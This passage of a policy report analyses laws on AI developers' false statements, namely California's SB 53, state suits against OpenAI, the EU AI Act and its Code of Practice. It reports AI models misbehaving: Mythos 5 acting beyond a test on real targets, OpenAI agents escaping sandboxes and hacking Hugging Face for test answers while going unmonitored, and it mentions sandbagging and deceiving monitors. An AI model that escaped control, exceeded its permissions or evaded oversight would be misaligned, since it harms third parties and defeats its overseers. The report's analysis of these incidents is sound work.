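
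### Later models and wider access

In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations and introduced Mythos 5, which it described as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It also gave the public Fable 5, a limited version with stronger safeguards. Days later the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using either model, and the company disabled both for all customers. By October it was offering security professionals three levels of access, with a newer model, Mythos 5.1, among the models available.

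Ordinary users of Fable 5 could not properly check the hacking claims, because its safeguards were meant to block that kind of use. Approved professionals have fewer restrictions and can learn more, but Anthropic decides whom to approve.

In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the safeguards off and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had not set out to test whether the model would act outside a simulation without permission, but the runs showed that it would. They were not a controlled test of its skill against a well-defended target. AISI also said that customers could not buy the model in the form it had tested.

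The most serious part of the April warning remains untested. Nobody knows what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview if Anthropic had released it to everyone, and this can't be inferred from the Glasswing data because most attackers never had the model. Few attacks would be expected whether withholding the model had worked or Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

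## California's false-statement rule and the state lawsuits against OpenAI

If Anthropic had lied about Mythos Preview's hacking skill, the FTC's deception test would have been of limited use, because many of the people at risk were not Anthropic's customers. Since January 2026, California has prohibited developers of the largest AI models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and this rule applies whether or not anyone bought anything. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the company's statements about its safeguards, the complaint's title page cited only much older laws.

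### Ability, risk and safeguards

An ability claim is about what a model can do, such as find unknown flaws in software. A risk claim is about how likely the model is to cause serious harm. A safeguard claim is about what the company does to prevent that harm, such as testing the model on computers with no internet connection.

A company may correctly say that its model can break into networks but wrongly say that its test computers are cut off from the internet. If its risk estimate assumed that the isolation worked, the estimate will probably be too low.

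The evidence also differs by type of claim. Testers can measure an ability, and an investigator can compare a safeguard claim with the company's logs. Nobody can fully check a risk claim in advance, because it is partly a forecast of what criminals, or the model itself, will do.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

California's rule is part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That many calculations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ a second. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose annual revenue, counting its affiliates, is above $500 million counts as "large" and has more duties. Workado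 would fall far below both the computing and revenue thresholds.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the report is basic information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

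The required items don't include benchmark scores or error rates, so a customer could read a compliant report and learn almost nothing about how well the model works.

The deadline improves on the voluntary promises that Google and others had made, which set no deadline. Google defended its missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental", and a company might make a similar argument under SB 53. The law doesn't count sharing a model as deployment if the developer does so mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception would be hard to apply to a model offered to the general public.

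Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These can cover models the public doesn't know about, such as Mythos Preview in early 2026. The summaries are confidential, so the state can use them but outside researchers can't.

A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

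### What the ban reaches

The central rule forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

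Suppose a developer announces, "Our new model gives no useful help to anyone making a biological weapon," but its unpublished tests show that novices using the model completed most of the necessary steps. SB 53 clearly covers this statement, and a regulator could prove it false from the company's files.

Suppose the same developer announces, "Our new model writes code as well as a senior engineer," although it fails half the tasks that a senior engineer would finish. SB 53 doesn't apply, even if many customers buy the model because of the claim. The claim is an ordinary exaggeration about ability, which the FTC and state consumer-protection laws already cover.

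The rule may cover only some false statements about hacking. A false statement that a model can't attack a power grid by itself would be about catastrophic risk, since the attack would have no human oversight. But a false statement that the model can't help a human hacker do the same thing might not be, because the definition includes expert help with weapons but not with hacking. Much of Anthropic's April warning was about people misusing Mythos Preview, so the law may cover that danger less well than its drafters intended.

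The ban applies to overstating catastrophic risk as well as understating it. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would be making a false statement about that risk. Silence is harder to punish because the rule covers statements. The state would have to show that an omission made one of the company's statements misleading, or that the company left out something its transparency report had to include.

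### Good faith and the $1 million cap

A statement is exempt if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely reported a low result from weak elicitation would have acted in good faith, but whether its statement was reasonable would depend on what it knew about better methods. A court might therefore have to decide how hard a developer should try to elicit dangerous capabilities from its own model.

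The FTC's test has no such exception. Some protection for honest mistakes makes sense here, because fining companies for sincere forecasts that turn out wrong would encourage them to publish less.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier draft of the bill allowed up to $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If the state caught one false statement in ten, the expected fine for each would be at most $100,000. A large developer could easily gain more than that by releasing a model a week earlier.

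SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones, so it sets no fine for smaller developers. The state might be able to pursue them under its general law against unlawful business practices instead.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The higher fine for repeat violations is sensible because a company that has already been fined cannot credibly claim it misunderstood the rule. Federal law could still override both state laws.

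### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

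The safeguards at issue protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They are supposed to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI says the framework requires them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

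OpenAI put this interpretation in the system card it published with the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

OpenAI itself gave the model the high rating, so under the Midas Project's reading, it broke its framework if the safeguards were missing, however autonomous the model was. Under OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy, but admits that it has no definitive way to measure it.

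When tests measure an ability only indirectly, a model's failure to demonstrate it is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The Midas Project adds that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for doubt, but a model can lead such benchmarks without meeting OpenAI's threshold.

Under SB 53, breaking a framework and misdescribing compliance with it are separate violations, and the good-faith exception covers only the second. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, it would have a defence for saying it was "confident in our compliance" but not for the breach itself. A court would still have to decide what the clause meant, and SB 53 has no rule on whether the court should favour the company that wrote the clause.

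OpenAI could easily have avoided this argument by changing its framework. SB 53 allows a developer to do so as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and requires it to describe that plan honestly.

The law also gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague, because a developer can break a promise of specific safeguards at a specific score but will almost never break a promise of "appropriate measures." Vendors were reluctant to publish accuracy figures for the same reason. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define their danger thresholds, but it doesn't specify how precise those thresholds must be.

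The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself.

### What California says OpenAI got wrong

California's November suit followed an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when agents running on them got out onto the internet. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction.) Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test.

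The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public with assurances that:

- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- it monitored its models robustly
- it tested them in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, that were strong enough to contain them
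- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during these experiments, ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The assurance about constant oversight looks the hardest to defend. If OpenAI heard about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, its monitoring was not working. "Appropriate" safeguards is a much vaguer phrase, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute its meaning at length. The exact wording of the assurances will matter in court, because a statement such as "we monitor our models" can be true even when the monitoring fails. The complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases them.

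These claims are mostly about safeguards, and the state does not accuse OpenAI of hiding its models' hacking skills. It says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it uses those warnings to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Other developers will surely notice that OpenAI's honesty about AI's abilities has become evidence against it. Still, the state is right that a company has less excuse for a weak sandbox if it knows its model is dangerous.

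The complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it told investigators there had been more than 80. This would be damaging if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but less so if most of the others were trivial or if OpenAI found them after it published its count. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

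That accusation also covers OpenAI's response to the investigation. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Officials can misdescribe events too. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the same attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July, but California's complaint describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. The difference matters because SB 53 would have required a transparency report for deploying a model but not for testing it internally.

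### Why the suit uses older laws

The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful practice, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those in other laws.

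The older laws have several advantages for the state. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect each false assurance to catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. An attack that exposed five datasets fell far short of the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes concerned managing the risk of a much worse escape. That reading seems reasonable, but OpenAI would contest it. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold and no specific exception for AI developers who acted in good faith.

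SB 53's incident rule would be just as hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack began during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion for tests applies.

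SB 53 also lets the Attorney General seek only fines, while the November suit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those orders could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million.

Nuisance law also spares the state from having to prove that anyone believed a false statement. The state must show interference with rights that a community shares, and it argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. If accepted, this theory could apply to almost any company with a serious security weakness, so a court may want a clearer limit.

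Lawyers have used similar arguments against social media companies, according to a Politico report quoted in Pirate's Cove's *PRC Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a partisan blog post that is sceptical of the suit. Experts told Politico that states may make progress where private organisations haven't. This happened in the Tesla cases.

OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law before the state sued. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 22 August the company urged the state to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, although it had opposed the bill a year earlier. The request addresses the gap that the July attack exposed, and the extension would also impose the same costs on OpenAI's competitors.

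### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He added that it would keep working with the Attorney General.

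The point about other laboratories has some merit as an argument about fairness. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also affected real people and organisations during a test, though the UK AI Security Institute ran that test. But the comparison doesn't rebut the accusation of deception. If a company says its sandbox is secure and it isn't, the statement is false even if every competitor's sandbox is also insecure. In the remarks that Boone quotes, Pusateri did not say whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate.

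In its August report, OpenAI admitted that its models had bypassed their isolation. The report will probably help the company show that it was open after the attack, but it can't be used to show that the earlier statements were true. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

### Florida's attack on reliability claims

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and its case is closer to what capability honesty ordinarily means. The complaint says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a reliable helper for nearly anything. It cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, posts about managing health care, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that the advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT can be wrong.

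As evidence of frequent errors, the complaint cites an international study by broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. It also describes courts fining lawyers who filed documents citing cases ChatGPT had invented, including one $10,000 fine in California, and a medical study in which people who consulted AI misdiagnosed themselves as often as people who didn't consult it.

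Much of this evidence doesn't test what the advertisements claimed. A chatbot could summarise the news badly and still be good at recording a harvest. The 45% figure covers several companies' products and dates from October 2025, so it doesn't measure GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the following April. The medical study is more relevant because OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for health questions, but it shows that the tool did not improve people's diagnoses, not that it made them worse.

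Florida also treats ability and reliability as the same thing. It accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks, because ChatGPT often gives inaccurate information. ChatGPT can plainly do many complex tasks. A better question is whether it does them reliably enough for a farmer who won't check the answers, and the state would have a stronger case if it tested the advertised tasks.

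One claim quoted in the complaint is OpenAI's July 2025 statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks. This is specific enough that anyone with the tasks and a group of human analysts could check it. The complaint's section on ChatGPT's unreliability contains no evidence against it.

OpenAI will presumably point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. This notice should help OpenAI more than Apple's footnote helped Apple, because the footnote contradicted Apple's headline, while the notice only qualifies OpenAI's claims. But the notice appears inside the product, so someone who has just watched an advertisement about health care won't have seen it yet.

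The state also treats the chatbot's own words as a capability claim, alleging that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language gives users the false impression that it has human characteristics. This idea could be useful where a chatbot tells a lonely user that it cares about them. If it applied to every use of "I", nearly all chatbots would count as misleading, including ones whose users know they are talking to software.

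### Safety claims and the other suits

Florida's most serious allegations are about safety. The complaint says that a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was unreliable on the kind of question OpenAI promotes it for. One death doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, but a company that tells families its product is safe needs to know that rate.

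In its complaint, California also disputes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. "Adequate" is a matter of opinion, so this allegation will be harder to prove than the one about constant oversight, which a judge can check against records of who was watching and when.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but coordinated their cases, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. Because of this overlap, the complaints aren't eight independent findings, but OpenAI still has to defend itself in eight courts, any of which could rule against it.

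According to Boone, these suits allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, partly by giving dangerous medical advice and pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies was about an error rate, a much narrower claim that investigators could have tested by checking enough patient summaries. No comparable test exists for "safe", because OpenAI and the states would first have to agree on which harms count and how rare they must be.

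A private lawsuit may produce a clearer ruling on what ChatGPT can do. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable legal and business advice. The owner says the advice led to defective confidentiality agreements. A lawyer can read those agreements and say whether they work, but the owner would still have to prove that OpenAI's claims led to the decision to rely on the agreements.

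### How the penalties compare

California's older law has a much lower maximum penalty per violation than SB 53, but the number of violations could be much larger.

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and its management; a large developer's compliance with its framework | $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any subject, if part of an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
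| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Any subject, in trade or commerce | $10,000 per willful violation |

California is suing two OpenAI entities, and each faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the maximum total would be $400,000, less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for every person who had read a misleading assurance, and a million people had, the maximum would be $5 billion. No court is likely to order that much, but the possibility gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle.

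Florida's penalty requires a "willful" violation, which the state can prove by showing that the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is close to SB 53's standard, because a company that should have known better can hardly claim its statement was reasonable. Florida has also sued Altman personally, so he could have to pay penalties himself, whereas SB 53 sets fines only for the developer. An executive who decides what to tell the public may worry more about a penalty he would pay himself than about a $1 million fine on the company.

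## The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose AI

California penalises certain false statements about AI, while the European Union's AI Act relies more on documentation. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it for regulators and give a shorter account to businesses that build products on it. The company doesn't have to publish either document.

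### What developers must write down

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to record how it trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation". Regulators can ask for this record. The developer must also give business customers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

The annexes, which list the minimum contents, require much less than those phrases, which suggest that both groups will get test results. The regulators' list, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, covers the model's intended tasks, design, training data, computing power and energy use. It mentions evaluation results only for the most powerful models. The customers' list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes no test results or known limits for any model.

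Suppose a model invents a source in 8% of its answers to legal questions. Its developer could cover every item on the customers' list without disclosing that rate. A customer building a legal research tool could argue that the list is only a minimum and that nobody can have a "good understanding" of the model without that figure. That is a good argument, but the Act doesn't specify how much more than the minimum a developer must disclose.

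Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either document unless the model is among the most powerful. Outsiders can test open-source models themselves, as they did with Llama 4, though a small business may not have the staff to do so.

### A form without test scores

In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, finished the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) to help developers comply. Its transparency chapter includes a form for the required information. The form has fields for the energy used in training and the largest image a model can accept, but none for test scores or known limits.

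Two of its other fields could still help a regulator catch a false claim. In one, the company enters the model's intended or restricted uses, as it describes them in places such as "promotional or sales materials". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could compare the answer with the company's tests. In the other, the company provides evidence of the model's identity, such as a cryptographic hash of the files. With a hash, the AI Office could confirm that a model it received for testing was the one customers downloaded.

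Companies that sign the Code also agree to answer customers' questions about a model's capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days, though they may protect trade secrets. The maker of the legal tool could learn about the 8% if it asked. Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, so a developer can't quietly rewrite its account after something goes wrong.

### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

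Article 13 of the Act is much more direct, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. The instructions for such a system must state how accurate users can expect it to be, by what measure, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Under this rule, Workado would have found it hard to present its 98% figure without mentioning that the test used research abstracts.

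Lawmakers have postponed the Article 13 duty, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the same law).

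Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a poor accuracy figure therefore has a reason to start selling early and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act has further rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could cause widespread harm. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties.

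*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, republished by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The article doesn't define what counts as a good evaluation.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The second requirement would fill a gap in the o3 report, where OpenAI didn't say what test result would have changed its conclusion.

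The company must also report every test result relevant to systemic risk, how it drew out the model's abilities, and, where a comparison makes sense, how people scored. It must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a software bug spoiled 30% of the answers, five samples would include at least one spoiled answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If it spoiled only 5%, the chance would be 23%, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

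The elicitation standard addresses understatement of a model's capabilities. Testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the tools customers are likely to use. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A company that reported a much lower score than an outside group had already obtained, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 3.6, would have trouble arguing that it met this standard.

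Developers already follow some of these practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' published methods with the Code and notes practices such as reporting results over five attempts.

A signatory must also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially and whose conclusions it can't control. The Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most tests. If the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

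A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption avoids pointless work on minor models, but it also gives companies a reason to want low scores. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the comparison even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

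Signatories must update the report when something seriously undermines their case for release, such as a new ability or an incident. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is less than a month away. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, one day more than the longest delay the Code would have allowed.

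### Signatories and refusals

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act." He had a point, because Article 55 requires testing but never mentions outside evaluators. However, the Code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it can show another way that it complies with the Act.

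Signing the Code reduces a company's paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code describes itself as a guide and says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so CSET slightly overstates the benefit when it says regulators will assume that a signatory complies.

### Who sees the results

The table shows what the Act and the Code require a signatory to disclose, and to whom.

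| Information | AI Office | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and general design | On request | Yes | Voluntary |
| Number of parameters (a measure of a model's size) | Exact figure, on request | A range | Voluntary |
| Reasons for key training choices | On request | No | Voluntary |
| Tests of dangerous abilities, for models with systemic risk | Full results by release | Not specified | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
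| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that every developer must publish. It may help an author find out whether a company used her books, but it does not describe how well the model works. The public summary of the Model Report is conditional and has no separate deadline, and the company may remove commercially sensitive details from it. Readers may learn more from the system cards that companies publish voluntarily.

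Confidentiality probably makes companies more accurate about danger, because they can be frank with the AI Office without helping attackers or attracting alarming headlines. The AI Office also gets the raw samples, which are harder to embellish than a summary.

For ordinary abilities, confidentiality does more harm than good. Few people read a confidential report, so a mismatch like the one outsiders found with Llama 4 might go unnoticed. The unit that would test models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A company could also tell the AI Office about a weakness and leave it out of its advertising. Officials must keep the company's secrets, so they may not be free to correct the public version. Publishing benchmark scores along with the test conditions would solve much of this without revealing anything dangerous.

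The Code does give the public one indirect source of information. Signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate if the evaluators publish what they find. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. As with Mythos Preview, the company chooses who gets access, but the Code requires it to publish its selection criteria.

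### The price of misleading the Commission

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to examine models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, refuses access to a model, ignores a request for information, or answers with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

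For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the Commission caught one misleading answer in ten and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine per misleading answer would be €60 million, far more than California's limit of $1 million even if the state caught every violation. Actual fines would probably be lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

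The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful but mistaken answer should not lead to a fine. The company has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

Oddly, the maximum fine depends on whether a question concerns a model or a product built on it. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of most products that developers build on their own models, which should include chatbots such as ChatGPT. For misleading answers about those products, the amendments refer to a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, set out in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. The same company would then face at most €200 million for a false answer about its chatbot, a third of the maximum for a false answer about the underlying model.

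Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for giving it false information, but not for false advertising. A company that advertised one accuracy figure and reported another to the Commission would still be giving it evidence against itself.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the separate rules for AI products, a company may decline a simple request but must be truthful if it answers. Article 101 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so ignoring a request would be risky.

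*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests. Some questions were about safety and security, and others were about copyright and transparency. The testing unit has 36 people, or roughly one for each developer.

The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman had told such companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

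Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, so the company could argue that the Act didn't apply to them yet. The Code, which OpenAI signed, is broader. It calls for incident reports throughout a model's life, and within five days for a serious cyberattack.

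*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. The Commission had announced no fines under these rules by early December.

### Misleading advertisements

False advertising to consumers comes under an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. An advertisement breaks the directive if it is likely to deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics and to affect a decision such as whether to buy it. These characteristics include the results of tests on the product, so advertising a misleading benchmark score could break the directive. Like the FTC's test, the directive covers the overall impression an advertisement gives and allows obvious exaggeration.

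Authorities can also require a company to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or too weak. This is much like the American duty of substantiation. Someone who bought an iPhone in Paris because Apple's page said "Available Now" could therefore make much the same arguments as an American buyer. The directive entitles harmed consumers to remedies such as compensation or a lower price.

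National authorities set most of the penalties. When several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. If a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover earned €5 billion of it there, the maximum would be at least €200 million. The directive doesn't protect business buyers, who have to rely on national law and a weaker directive on misleading advertising.

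In July 2020 a Munich court ruled at first instance that Tesla's German advertising for "Autopilot" was misleading, more than five years before California's regulator reached the same conclusion. Italy's consumer authority opened a case against DeepSeek in June 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case about seven months later, after the company promised better warnings. The Code's documentation form has no field for a model's tendency to invent facts.

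## Outside auditors: the White House accord and proposals for checking claims

The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models. Six American companies made a similar but looser promise on 29 September 2026, when leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House.

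### The accord and its deadlines

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
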